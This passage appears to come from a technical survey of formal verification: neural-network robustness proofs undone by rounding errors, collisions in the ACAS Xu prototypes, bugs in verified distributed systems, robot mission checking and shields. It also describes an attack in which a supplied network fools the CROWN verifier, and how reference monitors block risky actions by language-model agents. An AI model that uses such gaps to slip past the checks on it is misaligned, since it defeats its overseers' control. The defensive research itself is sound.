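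Researchers tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five neural network implementations, for 320 cases in all. In 82 cases, they found an image that the implementation misclassified although the verifier MIPVerify had reported that no such image existed. All five implementations failed at least once. The one using Winograd, a fast convolution method, failed most often, in 32 of its 64 cases.

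Jia and Rinard deliberately chose inputs for which the proof barely held, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary images. An error in the seventh decimal place rarely matters when the margin is large. It matters more if an attacker can choose the inputs, and more still if the attacker supplies the network. In a second experiment, Jia and Rinard built a network that another verifier, CROWN, wrongly reported as robust, and they showed how to magnify the network's rounding errors to the size of normal output scores. A company that accepts outside networks on the basis of a proof would be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

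Proving robustness against slightly larger changes than necessary does not guarantee that the deployed network is robust, because a network can amplify rounding errors. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would help only if the deployed network used it too, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offered it. The verifier can more practically round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the true value always stays between them. The result then holds only for a particular way of running the network, and switching to a faster convolution method can invalidate it. Designers can also restrict the network's values to steps coarse enough for rounding to remove any numerical error.

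### Verified outputs and simulated collisions

Even with perfect arithmetic, the ACAS Xu proofs would not show that the system prevents collisions. Each property relates a single input to the network's output for that input. In flight, the network gives advice every second, the aircraft turns, and the turn changes the next input. A proof about this cycle, called the closed loop, needs a model of how the aircraft moves. Katz and colleagues recognised this and suggested combining their method with the safe regions from the ACAS X work.

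In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the closed loop avoids collisions. All their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, immediate obedience to each advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. A real system would face much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

They made the problem finite by rounding the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks. At the coarsest setting, they rounded positions to the nearest cell of a 500-foot grid. They worked backwards from the collisions, which they divided into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to check whether their advice would have led to the collision. They repeated this second by second. If a chain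 reached back to more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, they had found a path from a normal start to a collision.

The search usually found such a path in under a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the paths on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other. In one case, a slow aircraft met a fast intruder, and the network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but this was too late. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path. A third case ended in a collision after 159 seconds. A few seconds earlier, the advice had switched from weak left to strong right as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles are the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of a range.

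None of this contradicts a proved property. A network can always command a turn when an intruder is dead ahead and still produce a sequence of turns that ends in a collision. Random simulation would also have missed most of these cases. Bak and Tran found an average of about 17 collisions in 1.5 million random encounters at equal height, and about one collision per 21 million encounters when the aircraft started at different heights. Developers often evaluate collision-avoidance systems by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without the system, and a good score can hide collisions that the system causes.

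Bak and Tran did prove that the version with rounded inputs never reaches a collision if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the top of its speed range. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. The same method could not prove safety between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found a collision in the original system at 964. The proof does not apply to the original networks, so an aircraft would have to use the rounding step too. Bak and Tran think this could appeal to certifiers because the rounded system again behaves like a large lookup table. The method only runs the network, so it works for any architecture with a small number of inputs.

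These results concern early prototype networks in simulation, and they do not show that any aircraft in service is unsafe.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Conventional software has a longer record of formal proof, and its failures follow a similar pattern. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol for keeping the copies consistent when machines crash. Such protocols are hard to implement correctly, and all three prototypes came with machine-checked proofs that their implementations were correct.

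Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading and testing the code and found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in the shim layer, the thin and mostly unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

Many of the shim bugs came from ordinary mistakes about how computers behave. Verdi's developers assumed that one read from the network would always return a whole request, so the server crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Verdi also deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. In another case, a function from the verified code ran out of stack memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover stack memory.

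The tool bugs are more alarming because they could make a proof worthless without anyone noticing. IronFleet's build tool read the verifier's first message but did not detect a later one reporting that the prover had crashed. It then reported the program as verified, even if the program contained an obviously false statement. The IronFleet package also included incompatible libraries that made the prover crash.

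One of the specification bugs was that IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivered it twice. Applications usually expect this of such systems, and IronFleet did it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider exactly-once execution part of the property they had set out to prove.

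Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without such proofs to see what the proofs had prevented. They counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems are larger and have more features and far more users. Still, the lack of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked. A verified component can break a proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a flaw that hides it.

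Such a proof also covers little of a working product. In the same sample, 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocol, 230 were in data storage and 160 were in management tools. A perfect proof of the protocol would have prevented about 2% of the bugs, although this percentage counts a fault in an administrator's tool the same as one that corrupts everyone's data.

### Which link broke

Sorting the failures by cause puts the neural networks and the distributed systems side by side.

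| Link that broke | Neural networks | Distributed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Properties covered single outputs and left out collisions | 2 bugs |
| Assumptions about the computer | Rounding in the deployed network | 3 bugs, from limits on memory and message size |
| Assumptions about the network and disk | Not part of these studies | 8 bugs |
| Verifier | Rounding inside the solver | 3 bugs |

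A faster solver would not have fixed any of these failures. Bak and Tran found their collisions by asking a different question, which required a model of the aircraft as well as the network. Rounding and memory limits can be added to the model, but they make the proof harder. The faulty interface components in the distributed systems typically had only a few hundred lines of code, and ordinary testing with a toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built for these areas detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Tests are therefore most useful where verified code meets the parts of the system that the proof only makes assumptions about.

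### Neural-network verification in 2025 and 2026

Solvers have improved greatly since Reluplex. At the annual VNN-COMP competition, the organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The original ACAS Xu properties, some of which once took days to solve, make up 186 of the problems. Three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47.

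The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Like the other leading tools, it uses the toy example's method on graphics processors, calculating bounds layer by layer and splitting the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

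The networks are also much larger. Several have millions of parameters, and one image classifier in the benchmark set has 138 million. But size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because proofs become hard when many inputs can vary at once. Some of the problems for that classifier allow changes to only one pixel, and another network with up to 67 million parameters has only two inputs. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 image problems in a set that included deliberately difficult ones.

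Networks trained for provable robustness also tend to be weak at their task. The better of two such networks trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, classified 42% of test images correctly. Only 28% were proven to stay correctly classified when pixel values changed by up to 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step a standard image file can record.

All of this is far from a general-purpose AI system. The competition's vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with large language models, have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. In one benchmark that uses text, including requests for medical advice, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies it. The tools verify only the small network, and only for inputs inside a box drawn around the numbers for a set of generated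 rewordings. The proof does not apply to a request whose wording falls outside that box.

Researchers have made some progress on verifying the closed loop, meaning a neural network together with the system it controls. One benchmark builds the controlled system's dynamics into the network, so that a tool can check whether the system always stays within a safe set of states. Three tools solved all 12 of the benchmark's problems, but the controlled systems have only two to six state variables.

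Rounding remains a problem. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but they do not claim this for the graphics processors it uses for larger networks. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification methods still assume real-number arithmetic. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample could overturn a proof only if it violated the property with no tolerance when the organisers ran the network on a fixed version of one software package. This makes the scoring repeatable, but a borderline case might still give a different result on other software.

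The verifiers also make mistakes. Even α,β-CROWN returned one incorrect result, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Some benchmarks now contain hidden counterexamples to catch tools that report false proofs. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof for each property it reports as true, so that a separate program can check the result.

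## Robots verified against models learned from data

Bak and Tran could search for collisions because they had equations for how an aircraft turns. Engineers have no such equations for the main risks of a robot that cleans anchor chains underwater. They have to estimate the rates at which its water jet will fail to clear a chain or will damage one, often from very little data. If they verify a mission as though these estimates were exact, they can approve one that should be rejected.

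Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots*, give the verifier a range for each unknown rate. The robot updates the ranges as it works and rechecks its plans before every cleaning attempt. The method extends conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only partial prior knowledge, from failures per trial to events in continuous time.

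### An underwater cleaning mission

Anchored chains hold floating wind turbines in place. In the simulated mission, an autonomous underwater vehicle inspects six of these chains. If marine growth hides a chain, the vehicle can clean it with a high-pressure water jet. An attempt may succeed, fail, or cause catastrophic damage to the chain or the vehicle. After a failure, the vehicle can try again or move on, but a skipped chain requires another mission later.

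The model is a continuous-time Markov chain, which has a rate for each possible change of state instead of a probability per step. If an event has rate λ, the chance that it happens within time t is 1 − e^(−λt). When several events are possible, the chance that a given one happens first is its rate divided by the total rate. With invented rates of 0.5 per hour for success, 0.3 for failure and 0.001 for damage, an attempt ends in damage with probability 0.001/0.801, or about 0.12%.

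The mission's probability of ever causing damage must be at most 5%, written P≤0.05 [F damage], and its expected energy use must not exceed what the battery has left. Among the plans that meet both limits, the vehicle picks one that cleans the most chains. Zhao and colleagues treat the rates for inspecting, travelling and preparing as known from earlier missions, but the rates of success, failure and damage are unknown.

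### Estimating a rate from data, or from none

Failed attempts are common enough to count. The standard Bayesian estimate treats the prior as if it were t₀ hours of earlier observation at a rate λ₀. After n failures in t real hours, the average of the posterior is

estimated rate = (t₀λ₀ + n) ÷ (t₀ + t)

Experts may disagree about both prior numbers, so Zhao and colleagues allow a range for each and keep the lowest and highest estimates those ranges produce. Suppose the experts put the failure rate between 0.1 and 0.3 per hour and give that opinion the weight of 10 to 20 hours of data. The estimate then lies between 0.15 and 0.25 after 4 failures in 20 hours, and between 0.19 and 0.21 after 40 failures in 200 hours.

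If the experts are wrong, the range can exclude the true failure rate. With 12 failures in 20 hours, the observed rate is 0.6 per hour, but the formula gives a range of 0.35 to 0.5. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, correcting a mistaken prior took the most data when the prior had a wide range and a high weight.

Damage is harder to estimate, because the vehicle has never caused any. Here Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, starting from a statement such as "with confidence c, the rate is below ε", and prove which matching prior gives the highest estimate. For a single threshold, a slightly pessimistic shortcut is

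highest estimate = ε + (1 − c)/c × e^(εt − 1)/t, for t up to 1/ε

The second term comes from belief in damage rates above the threshold. The worst prior puts this belief near the rate 1/t, which is high enough to be dangerous but low enough that t hours without damage would not be very surprising.

An engineer who is 80% confident that the rate is below 0.001 per hour gets a highest estimate of 0.0103 after 10 hours without damage, 0.0020 after 100 hours and 0.00125 after 1,000. The shortcut's estimate then stops improving. Even the exact calculation can never go below the engineer's chosen threshold of 0.001, however long the vehicle works safely, because the worst prior puts that 80% of the belief exactly at the threshold.

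In the mission, the prior assigns about 88% probability to damage rates below roughly one in 100 million per unit of time and about 10% to rates up to ten times higher. Because the remaining 2% can lie anywhere above that, the formula's highest estimate after 1,000 units of time without damage is still about 8.4 in a million, more than 800 times the lower threshold.

Zhao and colleagues prove that these intervals contain the posterior average of the rate for every prior in the chosen set. They also describe the intervals as containing the true rate, which their theorems do not prove. The average can be low while the true rate is high, as the example with the mistaken experts shows.

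### Checking every value in the intervals

An interval Markov model gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single value. It represents every ordinary Markov model whose probabilities lie within those ranges and add up to one. A verifier has to find the worst of these models without trying them all.

An example model of the vehicle has two states, "working" and "damaged". Each cleaning attempt damages a working vehicle with a probability between 1% and 3%, and a damaged vehicle stays damaged. The chance of damage over three attempts must be at most 5%.

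The calculation runs backwards, as in the corridor, but at each step it uses the value that makes the result worst. With one attempt left, the highest risk is 0.03. With two left, the risk is p + (1 − p) × 0.03. This is 0.040 if p is 1% and 0.059 if p is 3%, so the verifier takes 3%. With three left, it is

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0591 ≈ 0.087

A damage probability of 1% at every step gives the lowest risk, about 3.0%. The true risk is therefore between 3.0% and 8.7%, and the verifier cannot approve the plan. If the engineers could lower the top of the damage range from 3% to 1.6%, the highest risk would fall to 4.7% and the plan would pass. The verifier chooses the damage probability separately at each step, so the bound also holds if the probability changes between attempts, as long as it stays within the range.

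With more than two outcomes, the verifier has to divide the probability among them. Suppose an attempt causes damage with probability 1–3%, fails with probability 10–40% and succeeds with probability 60–90%. The verifier first assigns each outcome its minimum, which uses up 71%. It then assigns as much of the remaining 29% as possible to the worst outcome, damage, which rises to its maximum of 3%. The other 27 points go to failure, which rises to 37%, and success stays at 60%.

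Zhao and colleagues use a tool called PRISM-PSY to bound the mission's risk and energy use over all the rates in their intervals.

### The simulated mission

When the vehicle reached the third chain, eight possible plans included cleaning it, and all eight met both limits. The vehicle chose the plan that cleaned the most chains, but its first attempt to clean the third chain failed. That attempt used energy, so the plan was no longer allowed. Three plans tied for next best, and the vehicle picked one at random. The second attempt also failed, leaving five plans, and the third attempt succeeded. By the time it was cleaning the last chain, the vehicle had cleaned three chains, skipped one and found one that needed no cleaning.

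In another example from Zhao and colleagues, a vehicle repeatedly fails to clean the same chain. The range for the mission's chance of avoiding damage widens with each attempt. It stays above 95% for three attempts, but its lower end falls below 95% on the fourth, so the vehicle skips the chain. More data widen the range here because the time spent without success reduces the lowest success rate that the vehicle has to allow for, and slower cleaning means longer exposure to damage.

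This behaviour is sensible, but the evidence comes from a simulator in which the user sets the rates for each chain, so the simulated sea behaves as the model assumes. The experiment shows that the method can run during a mission and change the vehicle's decisions, but it cannot show that real damage follows a constant rate. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, a 2019 forerunner, applied related estimators to data from a real deployment of unmanned underwater vehicles.

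The method also needs much more computing time as missions grow, because every extra chain doubles the number of plans. The vehicle has 64 plans to consider at the first chain and 32 at the second. Almost all the computing time goes into model checking, and very little into estimating the rates. Engineers with specialist knowledge still have to decide which states and events belong in the model, because learning only estimates the rates and does not add events they left out.

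### When a camera supplies the state

Zhao and colleagues assume that the robot can observe its true state. Many robots instead rely on a camera and a neural network, which can be wrong about what is in front of them.

One response is to leave perception out of the proof. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, check that an agent never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, whatever information it receives. They state that this guarantee covers the agent's decisions, not the effects of those decisions. Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, include perception by translating the agent's program and surroundings into a Markov model, but the designer must supply the probability of each observation.

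In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) estimate those probabilities from data and allow for error in those estimates. In their example, a car approaching a stationary obstacle brakes only when its neural network detects the obstacle, and it must never come within five metres of it.

They first divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and count how often the network detects the obstacle in each. If it does so in 360 of 400 images in one bin, the detection rate is 90%, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 93%. With 20 bins, though, at least one such interval could easily be wrong. For 95% confidence in all 20 together, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.75%, which widens this one to about 84–94%.

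That interval is for the average detection rate over the bin, but the rate rises as the car approaches. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to all the data, measure how much it changes across each bin, and extend the interval by that amount at each end. In their synthetic test, the network detects the obstacle half the time at 35 metres. Across a ten-metre bin centred there, the detection rate falls from 62% to 38%, so the interval grows by 24 points at each end. A two-metre bin adds only 5 points at each end, but it contains fewer images, which makes the original interval wider.

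They then combine these intervals with a model of the car and its brakes. They prove that, with the chosen confidence, the true probability of avoiding a collision lies between the lowest and highest values the verifier calculates. The proof assumes that the car model covers everything the real car can do and that the intervals are widened enough. Cleaveland and colleagues say the second assumption largely held in their tests, and they leave its theoretical analysis to future work.

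For a more realistic test, they used the CARLA driving simulator and the YOLO11 object detector. They collected 181,000 images from 500 approaches at 6 metres per second, then ran 500 braking tests from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of them, which puts the true crash probability between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. Their method's range contained this result at every bin width they tried. An earlier method that used the measured detection rates without confidence intervals missed it every time. Without the extra widening, the new method worked only with small bins.

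So the method correctly described a car that crashes about two-thirds of the time. But its ranges were wide for large bins, and a wide range may be too pessimistic to show that a safe car is safe. The stated confidence level may also be too high, because the formula assumes independent observations and successive images from one approach look much alike. The 181,000 images therefore contain less information than the same number of independent ones would. The obstacle was always the same red Toyota Prius, so the proof does not cover a pedestrian or a lorry.

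Kwiatkowska describes an approach that analyses the perception network itself. In a parking example, the network converts a car's position into a square on a grid, and software computes which positions the network assigns to each square. This avoids estimating detection rates from samples, but the input is a position, which has far fewer dimensions than a camera image.

### Three kinds of bound, and how drift affects them

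Engineers may use the word "bound" for a Bayesian interval, a confidence interval or a worst-case proof, but the three mean different things. Suppose a robot completes 300 cleaning attempts without damage, and each attempt has the same unknown probability of damage.

A 95% credible bound is a statement of belief. With a uniform prior, an engineer can be 95% sure that the damage probability is below 0.99%. Another common prior lowers the bound to 0.64%.

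A 95% confidence bound does not need a prior. For the same data it is also 0.99%. The 95% means that the method gives a correct bound in at least 95% of repeated experiments, whatever the true damage probability is, not that this probability has a 95% chance of being below 0.99%. Cleaveland and colleagues' intervals are confidence intervals in this sense.

A bound that holds for certain has no confidence level. The 300 attempts alone show only that damage is not inevitable, because even a robot with a 99% damage probability could complete them all without damage by extraordinary luck. Useful bounds of this kind depend on assumptions, such as a limit on how hard a pilot will accelerate. The interval calculation above also gives such a bound, since the risk cannot exceed 8.7% if every probability lies within its range. When those ranges come from data, their uncertainty carries over to the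 bound.

Zhao and colleagues' intervals are ranges of averages over a set of priors, so they fit none of these descriptions. A verifier that uses them gives a worst case over the experts' opinions, with no stated probability that the true rate lies inside the interval.

Pooling old and new data can mislead when conditions drift. Suppose a robot fails 10 times in 1,000 attempts, then moves to rougher water where the failure probability is 5%, and fails 5 times in the next 100. If the engineer pools all the data, the 95% credible interval from a uniform prior and the 95% confidence interval both run from about 0.8% to 2.2%. Both exclude the current 5%, and neither calculation reveals the error, because both assume that the failure probability never changed. Using only the last 100 attempts would give a wider but more accurate interval.

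A bound that holds with certainty remains valid under any change that leaves its assumptions true. The safe regions for ACAS X apply in both busy and quiet airspace if the intruder flies straight and the pilot responds as assumed. If an assumption fails, the guarantee ends immediately, and the system can detect the failure only by checking the assumption separately.

For changing rates, Zhao and colleagues suggest detecting the change with statistical tests and then recalibrating the estimates. This works for frequent failures but is much less useful for catastrophic damage, because the damage rate can rise a hundredfold without producing any event to detect, and the first event may be the accident the engineers wanted to prevent.

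### Learning and verifying a world model together

In the methods so far, people choose the states, events or bins. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes that agents learn the whole world model and verify it continuously as they learn. The paper is a research agenda with no new experiments, but several parts of the proposed system already exist.

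| Part of the proposal | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards derived from a formal specification | Translations from temporal logic, some of them efficient to learn from | Wide use together with learned world models |
| Verification during learning | Methods that block unsafe actions, and theorems about safe changes of policy | Methods that scale without an accurate model supplied in advance |
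| Measured error of the learned model | Error bounds for compressed models learned by neural networks | Bounds that stay up to date as the agent's behaviour changes |
| New models written during operation | Language models that break goals into formal tasks, and world models built from small programs | A reliable loop between the language model and the verifier |

The third part matters most for the guarantee. A learned model simplifies the robot's surroundings, for instance by treating many slightly different camera images as one state. The model's abstraction error measures how far its predictions differ from what happens. If the predicted probability of any set of next states is wrong by at most 0.1 percentage points, the predicted risk over 50 steps is wrong by at most 5 percentage points. A verifier that finds a 2% risk in the model can therefore guarantee only that the true risk is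 at most 7%.

This calculation needs a bound on the model's error wherever the agent goes. Existing estimates often assume that the data come from a fixed distribution or that the agent has already explored everything. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot trained mainly in one corridor. It finds a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe, but it has rarely been there, and the model doesn't account for the forklifts. The average error over the training data may still be tiny, because almost none of those data come from the shortcut. Delgrange wants the agent to estimate the error separately for each area, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has more data.

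Another existing technique, safe policy improvement, handles uncertainty by keeping a set of models consistent with the data. The agent accepts a new policy only if it is at least as good as the old one in every model in the set. This applies the interval idea to policy changes. The practical versions need a lot of data and do not scale to general environments. Recent theorems extend the approach to neural networks, but Delgrange notes that there is still no practical algorithm that explicitly uses the world model to choose actions.

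Researchers have already combined learning and verification in some small control problems. *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2024) uses a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, to learn how the surroundings behave. The learned model is then used to improve the controller and to certify its probability of reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles. The certificate applies to the learned model, so it depends on the prior and the data, just as a credible interval does. Kwiatkowska, a co-author, lists scaling to complex networks and properties as a major unsolved problem.

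Delgrange's most ambitious suggestion is for unfamiliar situations, such as a blocked warehouse corridor. A large language model would write a new world model as a short program in the input language of a probabilistic model checker. The verifier would look for violations of the specification and return any counterexamples, and the language model would revise the program. The robot would then try the resulting policy and collect more data. Delgrange acknowledges that the programs may be inconsistent and that errors may grow as the model and the specification drift. The verifier can prove that a policy is safe in the program, but only observations from the warehouse can show whether the program leaves out a hazard, such as the forklifts.

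## Blocking an agent's risky actions at run time

Zhao and colleagues' underwater vehicle rechecks its plans before every cleaning attempt. A shield makes a smaller check more often, before each of the agent's actions. It looks up or computes the action's risk and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The agent can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify, because the shield evaluates only the action. Researchers first combined shields with learning agents in 2018, mostly in computer games. More recently, they have built similar checks for language-model agents that run commands and send files.

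### Comparing each action with the safest one

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) presents a shield for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. The agent tries random actions to learn what they do, so it can be dangerous during training. One of the tests was the arcade game PAC-MAN, where the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts.

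They first modelled the ghosts by counting, in small mazes, how often a ghost took each turning when the player was in a given zone, such as "near" or "to the north". These counts give a probability for each turning, which they reused in larger mazes. They then combined the ghosts and the maze into a Markov decision process. Leaving out the dots, which affect the score but not the danger, reduces the classic maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹².

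For each move the player could make, the model checker Storm then computes the lowest achievable risk, meaning the probability that a ghost catches the player within ten steps if all the player's later moves are as safe as possible. The shield keeps a move if

δ × risk of this move ≤ risk of the safest move

The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. At 1 the shield allows only the moves with the lowest risk, and at 0 it blocks nothing. Suppose δ is 0.5 and the available moves have risks of 1%, 1.5% and 4%. The shield then allows any move with up to twice the lowest risk, so it keeps the first two and blocks the third.

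This rule always allows at least one move, but the amount of risk it allows depends on how risky the safest move is. If the safest move has a 30% risk, the shield allows moves with risks of up to 60%. If the safest move has no risk, the shield blocks any move with even a one-in-a-million risk.

### Results with and without the shield

Jansen and colleagues trained a simple learning agent for 300 games in each maze. It gained 10 points for a dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost caught it.

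| Maze | Average score without shield | Average score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but the agent still never won in the largest one. Looking ten steps ahead isn't enough to stop several ghosts from surrounding the player. A longer horizon would require more computation, and the errors in the ghost model would build up over the extra steps. The shield for the largest maze already took about five and a half hours to compute on one processor core.

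The second test was a simulated warehouse in which forklifts could collide in narrow corridors. The agent completed 16% of its runs without a shield, 31% with a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, and 71% with eight crossings shielded. Shielding more than eight made little difference, because most of the danger was near the exit.

To compute these risks, the shield needs a map, the exact positions of everything relevant, a list of the unsafe states and the probabilities of the other agents' moves. The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a shield can keep an agent out of states marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the model wrongly marks a state as safe, the shield will let the agent enter it.

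### When permitted risks add up

The shield assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current move, but it doesn't enforce this. Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of an accident over four steps, and one available action carries an 8% risk while the others carry none. Taking the risky action once is within the limit, so a shield that only looks ahead allows it at every step. An agent that takes it all four times has a 28% chance of an accident.

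*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this problem. A shield could keep count of past risks, but it would then block actions because of dangers the agent has already survived. Such shields also tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can solve the problem completely. For example, a coin toss might send an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal door, with the risk of death limited to 50%. A policy that takes the fatal door in only one room, whether the left or the right, meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both rooms is certain to kill the agent.

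When an agent in the left room chooses the fatal door, the shield cannot determine what the agent would have done in the right room. Blocking the door in both rooms interferes with acceptable policies, while allowing it in both permits the unacceptable one. The designer can allow the door in one room and block it in the other, but the choice of room is arbitrary. This problem does not arise when the limit is zero, because the shield can then block every action that creates any risk.

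Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that always enforce the limit but block some acceptable policies. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then go through a log of the agent's choices and permit each one only if the worst policy the shield would allow, if that choice were added, still meets the limit.

Heck and colleagues compared these shields with Jansen and colleagues' rule and with a variant that allows a fixed increase in risk. Every test problem had a policy with no risk, so the original rule blocked every risky action. The variant often blocked none. In a power-management problem with a 1% limit, for example, it let the agent reach a bad state with probability 48%. Heck and colleagues' shield kept the risk at 1% and still allowed 79% of the agent's choices.

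However, the new shield is sometimes only slightly more permissive than a shield that allows only the safest actions. In one drone-delivery task with a 5% limit, the new shield allowed 26% of a reckless agent's choices, while the stricter one allowed 21%. With a 20% limit, the new shield allowed 66%. All these guarantees assume that the designers know the whole Markov decision process.

### Uncertain facts about an agent's files

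Nobody has a model like this for a language-model agent that works in a company's file system and sends emails. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Google and Google DeepMind, addresses the narrower question of how probable it is that a proposed action would break a security policy, given what has happened in the run so far. Answering this doesn't require predicting what the agent will do next.

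The starting point is the reference monitor, an old idea from computer security. When the agent proposes a tool call, such as sending a file, the monitor computes what would be true after the call. If the result would break the policy, the monitor blocks the call and returns the reason, so the agent can try something else.

Engineers can write such policies in Datalog, a language of if-then rules. One rule might be that a combined file is sensitive if either of its sources is. Earlier monitors needed every fact to be true or false, but the classifiers that look for sensitive data give probabilities. Rounding these to true or false too early can hide a risk. Suppose one message has a 45% chance of containing secret information and another has a 25% chance. With a cut-off of 50%, a monitor would treat both as harmless. The chance that at least one contains a secret is 59% if the classifier's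 errors are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep the probabilities and use them when applying the rules. In their main example, an employee asks an agent to remove sensitive data from file A, combine the result with file B and send the combined file to another company. A classifier gives a 90% chance that A is sensitive and a 20% chance that B is. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time.

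| Step | The output is sensitive if | Highest possible risk | Risk if all the facts are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redact A | A is sensitive and the redaction fails | 10% | 9% |
| Combine with B | The redacted file or B is sensitive | 30% | 27.2% |
| Copy the result | The combined file is sensitive | 30% | 27.2% |

If the company blocks transfers with a risk of 30% or more, a monitor that assumes independence lets this one through, while a monitor that uses the highest possible risk blocks it.

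### Why independence matters

The difference in that example is small, but it can be much larger when harm occurs only if several checks fail together. Suppose two detectors inspect every outgoing file, and each misses 5% of sensitive files, or 500 out of 10,000. If their errors are independent, the second detector misses 5% of the 500 files that the first missed, so both miss 25 of the 10,000, or 0.25%.

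But both detectors may have trouble with the same files, such as scanned documents. In the worst case they miss the same 500 files, and the second detector adds nothing. If we know only that each detector has a 5% error rate, the joint failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. A third detector with the same error rate lowers the estimate that assumes independent errors to 0.0125%, but the upper bound remains 5%.

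For two events with probabilities p and q, these limits hold whatever the relationship between the events:

chance that both happen ≤ the smaller of p and q

chance that at least one happens ≤ p + q, and never more than 1

Assuming independence causes much smaller errors when one event is enough to cause harm. If two files each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive is 9.75% if they are independent and at most 10% if they are not. The errors become serious when a company stacks several safeguards and multiplies their failure rates. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the extreme case of an agent that runs the same redaction tool twice on the same file. The second run misses whatever the first run missed, so if one run fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is still p rather than p².

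Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. If five files each have a 10% chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive is 41% if they are independent, but only 10% if they are always sensitive together. The method lets engineers declare that particular facts are positively correlated, negatively correlated or independent, which can tighten the bound when they have good evidence for the relationship they declare.

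### Computing the bound quickly

To find the highest possible risk exactly, a solver assigns a probability to every combination of true and false facts. Combinations that break the Datalog rules get zero. For each fact, the probabilities of the combinations in which it is true must add up to its known probability. Among all the probability assignments that meet these conditions, the solver finds the one with the highest chance of a policy violation. The example has six facts and therefore 64 combinations. With 40 facts there are more than a trillion, far too many to check before each tool call.

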